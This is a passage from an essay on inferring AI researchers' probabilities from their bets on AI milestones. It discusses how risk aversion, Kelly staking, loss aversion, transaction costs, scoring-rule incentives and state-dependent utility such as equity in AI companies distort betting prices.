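The table describes a very large bet, with a payout of $100,000. At a payout of $1,000, the largest shift in the table, for a credence of 50% and g = 5, shrinks from 25 points to 0.3. The approximate formula is almost exact for the smaller bet, but for the larger one it gives that cell a price of 18.75%, well below the true 25.3%.

### What counts as wealth

The formula depends on S/W, so a bet that is small for a professor with a paid-off house may be large for a doctoral student. EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey found a median net worth of $33,000 and a mean of $135,400 for families headed by someone under 35. *Median Net Worth by Age, According to the Fed* (Beren, 2026) gives a median of $155,600 for ages 35 to 44. These figures cover all US families, and some researchers at AI companies have far more. For a bettor with $33,000 and logarithmic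 utility, a $1,000 payout at a credence of 0.50 moves the price by about 0.4 points, and a $10,000 payout by nearly 4.

Net worth may still be the wrong measure of wealth, because it includes pension accounts and home equity, which are hard to spend on a lost bet. If a student treats the $5,000 in her bank account as her whole wealth, the $1,000 payout moves her price by 2.5 points. But a young researcher has decades of salary ahead of her. If she counts $2 million of future earnings as wealth, even a $100,000 payout moves her price by only about 0.6 points.

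Economic theory favours the broad measure for anyone who can save or borrow, because she can spread a loss over many years, but people's behaviour fits that measure badly. Schechter calculated an average coefficient of relative risk aversion under two assumptions about saving. Assuming that people cannot save gave 1.92, an ordinary value. Assuming that they can, which Schechter considers realistic, gave coefficients in the thousands. The sums at risk are so small when spread over a lifetime that only an absurdly high g can account for the caution people show. Schechter attributes this result to "narrow bracketing", which means judging a gamble by itself instead of as a small part of one's whole wealth.

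This makes W hard for an observer to determine. To correct a researcher's price for risk aversion, the observer needs to know which sum she has in mind when she decides, and she may not know it herself.

### What the amount reveals

So far the bettor has faced a fixed payout and decided only whether to accept. If she can choose how much to buy, the amount also carries information about her credence. Suppose she spends a share f of her wealth on contracts at price q. With logarithmic utility, she picks f to maximize

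p ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

f = (p − q) / (1 − q).

Under the Kelly rule, a buyer whose credence p is above the price q should spend (p − q)/(1 − q) of her wealth. A researcher with $200,000 and a credence of 0.40 who can buy at 0.30 should spend 0.10 / 0.70, or 14.3%, of her wealth. That is about $28,600, for a payout of about $95,000 if she wins. A seller, whose credence is below the price, should put up (q − p)/q of her wealth.

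John Kelly reached the rule without any theory of how people value money in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). He imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire, early enough to bet on them at even odds. If the wire is right 60% of the time, betting everything on each game maximizes the gambler's expected wealth, but he is certain to go broke if he keeps playing. His money grows fastest in the long run if he stakes 60% − 40% = 20% of it each time. The logarithm appears because repeated bets multiply wealth, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

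Kelly also noticed that if the gambler can bet on every outcome and the bookmaker takes no cut, he can ignore the odds and divide all his money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. The researcher would put $80,000 on the milestone at a price of 0.30 and $120,000 against it at 0.70, so the share of the money bet on the milestone equals the researcher's credence. Most of the two holdings cancel, because one contract of each kind always pays $1 in total, leaving the same $95,000 payout as the formula.

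An observer can therefore rearrange the rule to infer a credence, p = q + f(1 − q). Suppose a researcher worth $200,000 spends $2,000 on the milestone at a price of 0.30 and could have spent more. Her share is 1%, so her credence is 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.307. The purchase alone would have shown only that her credence was at least 0.30. But if her real credence is 0.40, this estimate is much too low, and assuming more risk aversion doesn't easily correct it. At g = 5, the same purchase implies a credence of 0.336, and g must be about 13 to reach 0.40. The observer can infer a credence from the amount only if they know both W and g. If the bettor is risk-neutral, the amount shows only whether her credence is above or below the price, since, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out, she stakes everything whenever the two differ.

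Real bettors stake much less than the rule recommends. Given their published credences, the rule recommended staking 10% of Remmelt's wealth and 76% of Abramovitch's on their AI crash bet. Their stakes of $5,000 and $25,000 match those shares only if Remmelt had $50,000 and Abramovitch $33,000, which seems low for an experienced trader. But neither could freely choose his stake, because they had to agree on one bet.

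Kelly wrote that his theory requires bettors to be able to choose how much they bet and to reinvest their winnings. A bet on an AI milestone in 2030 fails the second requirement too, since it pays out only once, years later. Someone with logarithmic utility should follow Kelly's rule even for a single bet, but his long-run argument for the rule doesn't apply to anyone else making such a bet.

Doubt about her own credence is probably a better reason for the researcher to stake less. Say she makes a long series of similar bets, staking 14.3% of her wealth each time on a credence of 0.40. If such events happen 35% of the time, her wealth hardly grows. If they happen 30% of the time, it shrinks by about 2% per bet. Halving the stake would cost her little if she is right and protect her if she is wrong. A stranger's willingness to take the other side should also move her credence towards the price,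 which lowers the recommended stake further.

In a market, people choose how much to bet, which largely cancels the effect of their risk aversion on the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that if all traders have logarithmic utility, and the rich hold the same range of opinions as the poor, the market price equals the average credence exactly, because buyers and sellers hold back in the same way. With other values of g and beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price in their simulations is typically within a percentage point of the average. A private bet between two people lacks this averaging.

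### The bets people have made

The correction for risk aversion is usually small because bettors stake so little. The table shows the credence that the buyer needed, on this theory, to accept each of three bets. The buyers' actual wealth is unknown, so the table uses the $200,000 from the earlier examples and the $33,000 of a typical young family.

| Buyer and stakes | Break-even, risk neutral | $200,000, g = 1 | $33,000, g = 1 | $33,000, g = 5 |
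|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomás B., $500 against $500 | 50% | 50.1% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Helm-Burger, $1,500 against $500 | 75% | 75.1% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Remmelt, $5,000 against $25,000 | 16.7% | 17.7% | 22.6% | 50.9% |

Risk aversion over total wealth barely matters for the two milestone bets. Even a young and very cautious bettor needs less than three extra percentage points of credence to accept them, which is small beside the uncertainty about what the milestones meant. Risk aversion can matter for the crash bet, which was fifteen times larger than Helm-Burger's. A bettor with $33,000 and g = 5 would need a credence of 51% to accept it, about double the 25% that Remmelt published, so Remmelt was either richer or less cautious than that.

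Most bets between researchers are closer in size to the first two. If a researcher with $200,000 won't risk $500 at even odds unless she is 60% confident, the declining value of each extra dollar explains about a tenth of a percentage point of the 10 extra points she requires. Laboratory subjects are often just as cautious over much smaller sums.

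## Why small stakes do not restore the simple reading

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) note in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* that laboratory subjects act as if risk averse even over the small sums that experiments normally pay. So the usual advice to keep the sums small may not solve the problem of risk, even though the declining value of money hardly affects a $500 bet.

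### Caution over a few dollars

The best-known evidence comes from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). They gave each participant a list of ten choices between a safe option, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. Both options had a 1 in 10 chance of paying their higher sum in the first row, a 2 in 10 chance in the second, and so on down to the tenth, where the higher sum was certain. The experimenters picked one row at random and paid out the participant's choice in that row.

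The risky option has the higher expected payment once the chance of the higher sum passes about 45%. A risk-neutral person therefore chooses the safe option in the first four rows and the risky one after that. Participants chose the safe option 5.2 times on average, and about two thirds of them chose it more than four times, although nobody could win as much as $4. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the sums by 20, 50 or 90, first hypothetically and then for cash.

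| Scale | Safe option pays | Risky option pays | Safe choices, real money | Safe choices, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 or $1.60 | $3.85 or $0.10 | 5.2 | not asked |
| 20 | $40 or $32 | $77 or $2 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 | $100 or $80 | $192.50 or $5 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 | $180 or $144 | $346.50 or $9 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

The two largest scales had only 19 and 18 participants, because they were expensive to run. At the largest scale, six of the 18 chose the safe option in every row before the tenth. They turned down a 90% chance of $346.50 because of the 10% chance of getting only $9.

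Someone who makes six safe choices still prefers the safe option when the chance of the higher sum is 60%. An observer who assumed she was risk neutral would conclude that she thought the chance was below 45%. That estimate would be more than 15 percentage points too low, even though she knows the exact chance.

In Holt and Laury's experiment, raising the hypothetical sums made almost no difference to how much risk people avoided. Holt and Laury concluded that people underestimate how much they will avoid risk when the money is real. A researcher who says in an argument that she would bet $1,000 at certain odds may therefore well back out when someone accepts.

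Other economists objected that participants always faced the small payments before the large ones, which might have exaggerated the effect. Holt and Laury's 2005 reply, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects*, reported an experiment in which most participants saw only one payment level. Participants made an average of 5.7 safe choices at the original sums and 6.7 at 20 times those sums. With hypothetical money, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7 respectively. Smaller payments make people less cautious, but in both experiments people were still cautious at the smallest ones.

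### Why wealth cannot explain it

The declining value of money cannot explain this caution, even if we assume a larger g. The economist Matthew Rabin proved this in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. His theorem assumes only that a person maximizes the expected utility of her total wealth and that each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before. If she would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, then she would also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, including a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet, though many people would refuse the first.

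Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, gives the reasoning for a smaller bet, in which a person refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11:

1. She refuses because the $11 she might gain are worth no more to her than the $10 she might lose. On average, each dollar she might gain is worth at most 10/11 of each dollar she might lose.
2. Each dollar is worth no more than the one before, so the last dollar of the gain is worth at most 10/11 of the first dollar of the loss. Those two dollars are $21 apart.
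3. If she would refuse the same bet when $21 richer, the value of a dollar falls by another eleventh over the next $21, and so on.

By these steps, a dollar will be worth less than 2% as much to her once she is $880 richer as it is now. Rabin's sharper upper bound is 1/2,000. Adding up the steps, 21 + 21 × (10/11) + 21 × (10/11)² and so on, gives 231, so even an unlimited gain is worth at most about as much to her as 231 of her present dollars. She would therefore refuse any bet with an even chance of losing $250, whatever she could win.

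Rabin shows that the problem remains even if a person refuses such a bet only below some level of wealth. Suppose she turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 only while she has less than $350,000, and the value of an extra dollar stops falling above that level. Starting from $340,000, she would still refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

The theorem applies to the utility of total wealth, so it does not apply if people value each payment separately. Holt and Laury made this assumption, and a single utility function of the payment fitted their results at all four scales quite closely. Rabin prefers to explain caution over small bets by loss aversion and narrow bracketing, which means judging each bet in isolation. His evidence for the bracketing includes a bet Paul Samuelson offered a colleague, with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. Many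 people would refuse one such bet, yet nearly everyone would accept a hundred of them together, with an expected gain of $5,000 and a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. Offering a researcher many AI bets as a package might therefore reduce her caution. It would help less than a package of coin flips, because one burst of fast progress could decide most of the AI bets the same way.

### The loss-aversion price

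The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew attention to loss aversion in 1979. In the simplest model of it, a person values a gain of x dollars as x and counts a loss of x dollars as λx, where λ is greater than 1. Gains and losses are measured from what she has now, and her total wealth does not affect the values.

A buyer's possible loss now counts λ times in the formula for her expected gain, so she accepts if

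p(1 − q)S ≥ λ(1 − p)qS.

The payout S appears on both sides and cancels. Solving for q gives

highest buying price = p / (p + λ(1 − p)).

For a seller, the gain and the loss change places, and the same steps give

lowest selling price = λp / (λp + 1 − p).

With λ = 2, a researcher with a credence of 0.50 buys only at 0.33 or below and sells only at 0.67 or above. With a credence of 0.10, she buys at 0.05 or below and sells at 0.18 or above. If an observer asked one researcher for a buying price and another for a selling price, the two would seem to disagree by a factor of more than three even if both gave the milestone 10%.

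Since S cancels, cutting the stake from $1,000 to $1 does not change these prices. The same holds in a common version of the theory where the value of a gain or loss grows as a power of its size, as long as the power is the same for both. The effect of ordinary risk aversion on the price, by contrast, shrinks in proportion to S, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Loss aversion does not fade in this way because a loss-averse person's valuation of money has a kink at zero, which looks the same at any scale.

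This explains why the researcher in the earlier example won't risk $500 at even odds unless she is 60% confident. She accepts a bet priced at 0.50 if her credence is at least λ / (λ + 1), which is 60% when λ = 1.5.

Loss aversion divides the odds in favour of an event, p / (1 − p), by λ for a buyer and multiplies them by λ for a seller. An observer who knows both of a person's limiting prices can therefore work out her credence without knowing λ, by converting the prices to odds, multiplying them together and taking the square root. For example, prices of 0.053 and 0.182 correspond to odds of 0.056 and 0.222, which give combined odds of 0.111, or a credence of 10%. This works only if loss aversion alone separates the two prices, and a single accepted bet does not reveal either price.

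### How large is λ?

Economists and psychologists disagree about how large λ is and whether it stays above 1 for small sums. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. An earlier meta-analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, which used 19 studies and stricter inclusion criteria, found 1.31.

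Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, argue that common methods inflate estimates of loss aversion. A typical experiment offers a series of bets with an even chance of winning $100 or losing a set amount, which rises from $10 to $25, $50 and $100. No loss exceeds the gain, so a participant who answers at random appears to have a λ of about 3.5. Listing the losses in increasing order also encourages people to accept only the first and most favourable bets.

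When Zeif and Yechiam repeated an experiment of this kind, 23% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. They then listed the losses in random order, ranging equally far above and below the gain, and 51% accepted the same bet. Across five studies with 2,001 participants, they found no loss aversion for small sums, but λ was 1.16 for average losses of $40 and 1.54 for sums around $100.

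Small stakes would help if λ fell to 1 for small sums, but Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, think it does not. They point out that a person may accept an even bet because she weights a 50% chance of winning more heavily than a 50% chance of losing, which would hide her loss aversion. They therefore measured the kink at zero with a series of choices that separates it from how people weight probabilities. Among 266 students in Rotterdam, λ was between 1.25 and 1.45, whether the sums were around €10 or 200 times larger. Loss aversion was slightly weaker at the small sums, but the difference was usually not statistically significant.

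Both sides relied on hypothetical choices, and Holt and Laury's results give reason to doubt that people know how they would act with real money. But the dispute matters less for bets between AI researchers, because it is mainly about experiments that pay a few dollars. Zeif and Yechiam find clear loss aversion at $100, and most of the bets people have actually made on AI are for $500 or more.

The table gives the range of prices at which a person will not bet, with λ set to Zeif and Yechiam's $40 value and to each of the two meta-analytic means.

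| Credence | λ = 1.16 | λ = 1.31 | λ = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% to 11% | 8% to 13% | 5% to 18% |
| 40% | 36% to 44% | 34% to 47% | 25% to 57% |
| 50% | 46% to 54% | 43% to 57% | 34% to 66% |
| 90% | 89% to 91% | 87% to 92% | 82% to 95% |

Averages also hide large differences between people. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, surveyed 3,000 Americans in representative samples, with real payments, and found that about half were loss tolerant (λ below 1). When offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, 60% of the representative sample took the bet, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Loss aversion was more common among people with high scores on cognitive tests. Chapman and colleagues also asked 87 experts, mostly economists, to predict the results, and only 10% of these experts said they would take the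 bet themselves.

AI researchers are probably closer to the students and the experts than to the general public, so most of them are likely to be loss averse. Some will not be, and their prices will be off in the opposite direction. Someone who is barely willing to accept the $10 against $12 bet has a λ of 10/12, or about 0.83. With a credence of 0.40, she will buy at up to 0.44 and sell at anything above 0.36. Between those prices she will take either side, and an observer who sees her buy at 0.43 will wrongly conclude that her credence is at least 0.43.

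People who accept bets in public are likely to be less loss averse than those who do not. Remmelt gave himself a 25% chance of winning the AI crash bet and accepted a price of 16.7%. His credence implies odds of 1 to 3 and the price implies odds of 1 to 5, so if he was betting only for the money, his λ was at most 5/3, or 1.67. With a λ of 2 he would have needed a credence of 28.6% to accept, so a study of accepted bets would not include a person who shared his views and had a λ of 2.

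### The cost of agreeing terms

Even a risk-neutral person with no aversion to losses has a reason to pass up small bets. The two parties have to settle the terms and check years later who won. Let c be what this costs one party, in money or in the value of their time. A buyer's expected gain from the bet itself is (p − q)S, so she buys only if that covers the cost:

highest buying price = p − c / S.

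A seller likewise wants at least p + c/S. Suppose a researcher needs three hours to agree terms and values her time at $100 an hour, so c = $300. For a payout of $1,000, the price has to be at least 30 percentage points better than her credence. If her credence is 0.40, she buys only at 0.10 or below and sells only at 0.70 or above. For a payout of $10,000, the gap is 3 points. For a payout of $100, no price is good enough, since she would use $300 worth of time to win less than $100.

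Fixed costs make the simple reading less accurate as the stake falls. Ramsey described the same problem as a "reluctance to bother about trifles", but the formula quantifies it. Fixed costs also explain why some people refuse bets, as Barnett did with a further bet on his milestones.

The effort of arranging a bet can deter people even when the stakes are large. In one online exchange, a forecaster was open to bets of up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. The first person to reply said this was perhaps too little to be worth it, and was also unsure that defining the milestone well enough to bet on was worth the time. If that person expected a 10-percentage-point advantage on a $10,000 payout, the expected gain was $1,000, so refusing because of the effort would imply that avoiding it was worth more than $1,000 to them.

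People can spread the cost over several bets. Barnett and Besiroglu did this by offering one list of milestones to anyone, so takers only had to read the terms. Prediction markets reduce the cost further because traders don't negotiate at all. If a trader whose time is worth $100 an hour spends five minutes reading the rules, c is about $8, which shifts the price by less than one point even when the payout is only $1,000. The trader also needs time to form an opinion, but a researcher may already have done that for her work.

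### Paying more for better answers

If small payments give people too little reason to think, larger payments should produce better probabilities. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested this in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, where modest research funds could pay for large incentives. The 301 participants, all current or former university students, each considered 30 events based on rolling two ten-sided dice. The events had chances between 3% and 90%, and the experimenters paid for one event chosen at random.

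The payment followed the quadratic scoring rule. A participant who reported probability r received 4,000 × [1 − (1 − r)²] CFA francs if the event happened and 4,000 × (1 − r²) if it did not. 4,000 francs was then about $8.80. Participants chose from a printed table of payments and did not have to name a probability.

Choosing a report under this scheme amounts to betting on the event by buying small contracts at steadily rising prices. For example, raising the report from 0.40 to 0.41 adds 47.6 francs if the event happens and takes away 32.4 francs if it does not. This is equivalent to buying a contract that pays 80 francs if the event happens, at a price of 0.405 per franc of payout. A risk-neutral person stops when the price reaches her credence. A risk-averse person moves her report toward 0.50, which pays 3,000 francs whatever happens, so she stops below her credence if the event is likely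 and above it if the event is unlikely.

Armantier and Treich varied the payments in seven groups of 41 to 48 people. One group could win ten times as much, up to 40,000 francs, slightly more than a university graduate's monthly starting salary. Another saw the same sums but knew they were hypothetical and that everyone would get a flat 3,000 francs. Two groups received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened, whatever they reported, which gave them a financial interest in it. The last two received 2,000 francs and could bet any part of it on the event, getting back two or four times their bet if it happened.

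The table gives the reports that their fitted curves imply for two events from the simplest series, where participants could find the true chance without calculation.

| Group | Report for a 70% event | Report for a 90% event |
|---|---|---|
| Standard payment | 65% | 84% |
| Ten times the payment | 57% | 67% |
| Hypothetical large payment | 68% | 88% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happens | 61% | 79% |
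| Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event happens | 57% | 74% |
| Side bet that pays double | 61% | 78% |
| Side bet that pays four times | 57% | 73% |

Larger payments made the answers worse. Near the middle of the scale, when the true chance rose by 10 points, reports rose by about 7 points under the standard payment and by only 3 under the tenfold one. Reports were as distorted for unlikely events as for likely ones. For a 5% event, the fitted report is about 13% under the standard payment and 35% under the tenfold one, so anyone who used the tenfold payment to ask about an unlikely AI milestone might get an answer seven times the true chance. Reports in the hypothetical group were the closest to the truth on average, but they were also the most scattered, and participants in that group more often ranked events in the wrong order.

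The bonus lowered the probabilities participants reported for likely events, as theory predicts. Someone who will receive 8,000 francs if an event happens can reduce her risk by reporting a lower probability, because the scoring rule then pays her more if it doesn't. But the effect was smaller than the theory implied. With the larger bonus, a risk-averse person should understate every probability, yet participants still overstated the low ones. Side bets had a similar effect. Participants tended to bet on the most likely events while lowering their reported probabilities for them, using the scoring rule as insurance for the bet.

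The experiment can measure bias so precisely because all these participants could, at least in principle, work out the true probabilities. It does not test whether payment makes people research a hard question more carefully, which may be the strongest reason for paying AI forecasters.

Armantier and Treich also show that reducing the payments does not reliably reduce the bias. The effect depends on how a person's relative risk aversion changes with the amount she can win. If it rises, as their participants' did, smaller payments reduce the bias. If it falls, cutting the payments can increase the bias before further cuts reduce it. With constant relative risk aversion over the payments, cutting them has no effect. Armantier and Treich suggest that unpaid questions may be preferable for anyone willing to accept more noise for less bias.

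### Choosing a stake

A larger payout reduces the effect of fixed costs on the price a buyer will pay but increases the effect of risk aversion. The table shows how many percentage points each effect takes off the highest price that a buyer with a credence of 0.50 will pay. The risk aversion columns use logarithmic utility of total wealth, and the loss aversion column uses λ = 1.5.

| Payout | Fixed cost of $300 | Risk aversion, $200,000 of wealth | Risk aversion, $33,000 of wealth | Loss aversion |
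|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 30 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 10 |
| $10,000 | 3 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 10 |
| $100,000 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 27 | 10 |

Total distortion is smallest at the payout where the fixed cost and risk aversion lower the price by equal amounts. That payout is about $22,000 for the wealthier buyer and about $9,000 for the other. At those payouts, the two effects together lower the price by about 3 points for the wealthier buyer and 7 points for the other. Loss aversion lowers it by another 10 points or so at any payout.

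These figures probably understate the effect of risk aversion. They take a person's whole wealth into account, but Holt and Laury's participants were far more cautious than their wealth could explain, and they became more cautious as the sums grew. A more cautious buyer does best with a smaller payout, and the fixed cost matters more when the payout is smaller.

Two bettors also have to agree on one payout, and the best payout for each may be very different. The person who found $10,000 too small proposed that the forecaster put up $50,000. The forecaster declined because $50,000 was a large fraction of their savings and because they too expected AI to automate much of software engineering by 2031.

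## When money is worth more or less if the milestone arrives

Money can be worth more or less to a bettor depending on whether the event she bets on happens, which economists call state-dependent utility. A software engineer who bets that AI will automate her profession may collect her winnings in the year she loses her job, when she needs the money more, or in the year her shares in an AI company make her rich, when she needs it less. A bet on a football match rarely has this problem, because the result changes little else in the bettor's life. State-dependent utility can change the odds the engineer accepts much more than ordinary risk aversion does, and lowering the stake doesn't reduce the effect.

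### The formula

Let m be the worth of an extra dollar to the bettor if the milestone arrives, divided by its worth if it does not. She buys a contract with payout S at price q. If the milestone arrives she gains (1 − q)S dollars, each worth m, and if it does not she loses qS dollars, each worth 1. She breaks even when

m p (1 − q) S = (1 − p) q S.

The payout cancels, which leaves

q / (1 − q) = m p / (1 − p).

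The odds implied by the highest price a bettor will pay equal the odds implied by her credence multiplied by m, the value of money to her if the milestone arrives relative to its value if it doesn't. At a credence of 0.50, the odds implied by her price therefore equal m. A bettor with m = 0.2 pays up to 0.17, one with m = 1 pays up to 0.50, and one with m = 2 pays up to 0.67.

| Credence | Price, m = 0.2 | Price, m = 0.5 | Price, m = 2 |
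|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 64.3% | 81.8% | 94.7% |

Risk aversion and loss aversion lower a person's buying price and raise her selling price, so an observer can tell from the gap between the two that something is wrong. Here there is no gap, because a seller's gains and losses are the buyer's with the signs reversed, and she switches from buying to selling at a single price. An experimenter who raised the price a cent at a time would find a clean switching point at 0.17 and might well mistake it for a good measurement of her probability.

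### Shares, salaries and the end of money

With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth 1/W to a person with wealth W, so m, the value of a dollar with the milestone relative to its value without it, is her wealth without the milestone divided by her wealth with it. Suppose a researcher has $200,000 in savings, plus shares in an AI company that will be worth $1.8 million if the milestone arrives and $200,000 if it does not. Her total wealth will be $2 million or $400,000, so m is 0.2. If she thinks the milestone is 50% likely, she will pay at most 17 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it arrives. If her relative risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, m is 0.04 and she will pay less than 4 cents.

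Many researchers at AI companies have much larger holdings. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per worker across about 4,000 employees, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, its employees held about 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other share awards, worth over $270 billion at the first day's close. The company had about 5,300 employees, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts their average worth at over $40 million.

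A large holding makes m small only if its value depends heavily on the milestone. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price of $83. If a milestone raised the share price by the same proportion, someone whose whole fortune was in the shares would have an m of 0.85, and at a credence of 0.50 she would pay 0.46. If the milestone tripled the share price, she would pay 0.25. m also depends on how she plans to use the money. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the value of an extra dollar to a donor depends largely on what a donation could achieve with and without the milestone.

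A researcher who would lose her job if the milestone arrived is in the opposite position. Suppose she has $200,000 in savings and expects to earn another $1 million, or only $400,000 if the milestone arrives. Her wealth is $1.2 million without it and $600,000 with it, so m = 2. At a credence of 0.50, she will pay up to 67 cents for the contract. At that price she expects to lose money on it, as people do on fire insurance.

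One person can have both kinds of exposure. If the milestone would cost a researcher $1.5 million in pay but raise the value of her shares from $1 million to $4 million, m is 0.63. If her shares would rise only to $2 million, m is 1.25. An observer who knows that she owns shares, but not the amounts, can't tell whether her price is above or below her credence.

Two people can therefore bet against each other without disagreeing. Suppose the shareholder with m = 0.2 and the employee with m = 2 both have a credence of 0.50. The shareholder sells at any price above 0.17 and the employee buys at any price below 0.67, so a contract at 0.40 suits them both. On the simple reading, the shareholder's credence is at most 0.40, when it is actually 0.50. The no-trade theorem doesn't rule out such a bet, because both parties want protection as well as profit. Bets against AI can also offer protection.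 An investor whose wealth would halve in an AI crash could sensibly have taken Remmelt's side of the crash bet with a credence of only 9%, although the bet broke even at 16.7%.

In the extreme case, money is useless after the milestone. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that money was "only valuable to me prior to the point of no return", meaning the time after which people can no longer change how AI turns out. He gave about a 50% chance that this point would come by 2030. With m = 0, he should pay nothing for a contract on it, whether his credence is 10%, 50% or 90%. If he cared only about money, he should even sell the contract for a cent, because he would owe the dollar only once money no longer mattered to him. An observer would wrongly infer from that sale that he thought the milestone very unlikely. The usual remedy is for the other side to pay in advance, but Kokotajlo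 said that he would do better to take out a low-interest loan, and that he did not need money anyway.

He looked for something other than money to bet with. Writing as kokotajlod (2020), in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, he suggested paying people with longer timelines for a promise of public credit if they came round to his view, or for two recorded conversations of two hours each. He also suggested a swap of labour, in which the other person would spend some of their working hours on his projects for five years, and he would spend the same share of his hours on theirs for the rest of his life.

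Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that he would give the credit anyway. He priced the conversations at $1,000 an hour, up to $4,000, and did not expect him or Kokotajlo to change the other's mind. He refused the swap because he thought he would probably be 10 to 100 times less useful on projects he did not believe in, a criticism Kokotajlo accepted. These answers reflect the value of Shah's time and his doubts about his own usefulness, and it is hard to see how to get a probability from them.

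### The rest of the expert's fortune

In *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, Kadane and Winkler (1987) considered everything that affects the expert's fortune, including what she owns apart from the bet. They found that keeping the payoffs small, as de Finetti proposed, is not enough, and that her fortune apart from the bet must also be independent of the event.

The shareholder who has $2 million if the milestone arrives and $400,000 if it doesn't violates this condition. With a credence of 0.50 and a contract that pays $100,000, she buys at 0.161 or below and sells at 0.173 or above. As the payout shrinks, both prices approach 0.167, which closes the gap of about one point between them but leaves them about 33 points below her credence.

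Kadane and colleagues tested three procedures against this problem: paying the expert in lottery chances, using a scoring rule, and using promissory notes, which are contracts like those in the examples here. All three can return a number other than the expert's credence when her utility is not linear and she has another stake in the event. Armantier and Treich found a mild form of this in their participants, who reported lower probabilities for an event when a bonus was tied to it.

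The effect is especially strong when the expert can trade on the event in a market. The researcher with $200,000 who followed the Kelly rule, buying at 0.30 with a credence of 0.40, will have $266,667 if the milestone arrives and $171,429 if it does not, so m is 0.643. Her odds on a further small bet are 0.643 × 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.43, which is a price of 0.30. An observer who now asks for her price learns only the market price, because she would have kept buying until the two matched, whether her credence was 0.40 or 0.80.

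Market prices still reflect a financial stake in the milestone if most traders share it. Suppose all the traders have logarithmic utility and the same credence. The odds implied by the market price then equal the odds implied by that credence, multiplied by the traders' total wealth without the milestone and divided by their total wealth with it. If the milestone would make them 50% richer as a group and they all think it is 50% likely, the contract trades at 0.40. This distortion is unintentional, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people with stakes in AI companies may also push market prices deliberately to influence public views of AI timelines. Thinly traded markets on distant events are the easiest to move.

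### Dollars and yen

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane used an example about exchange rates to show that an observer cannot discover m by offering more bets. In a version with two outcomes, a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen next year, and the observer wants to know a trader's credence that it will buy 100.

1. The observer offers bets in dollars. The trader is indifferent between a contract that pays $1 if the rate is 100 and one that pays $1 if the rate is 150. The observer assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both outcomes and puts her credence at 0.50.
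2. She can change her dollar into 100 yen in one outcome and 150 yen in the other. She must therefore also be indifferent between receiving 100 yen if the rate is 100 and receiving 150 yen if the rate is 150.
3. A second observer offers bets only in yen and assumes that a yen is worth the same to her in both outcomes. Her indifference then means that 100p = 150(1 − p), so her credence is 0.60.

Both observers have calculated correctly, but at most one can be right, because a dollar and a yen cannot each have the same value to her in both outcomes. The trader's prices obey the laws of probability in each currency, so no Dutch book would reveal a mistake. The same ambiguity would arise if a bet on AI paid out in company shares. Suppose a share will be worth $300 if the milestone arrives and $100 if it does not. A researcher who switches from buying to selling at a price of 0.50 when the bet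 is in dollars will switch at 0.75 when it is in shares.

In general, betting behaviour alone cannot separate a person's probability for an outcome from the value of money to her in that outcome, because bets depend only on the product of the two. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the formal reason. Every bet keeps the same expected value if we replace the credence p with any other probability p′ between 0 and 1, and multiply the value of money by p/p′ if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − p′) if it does not. A researcher with a credence of 0.50 and m = 1 therefore makes the same bets as one with a credence of 0.20 and m = 4.

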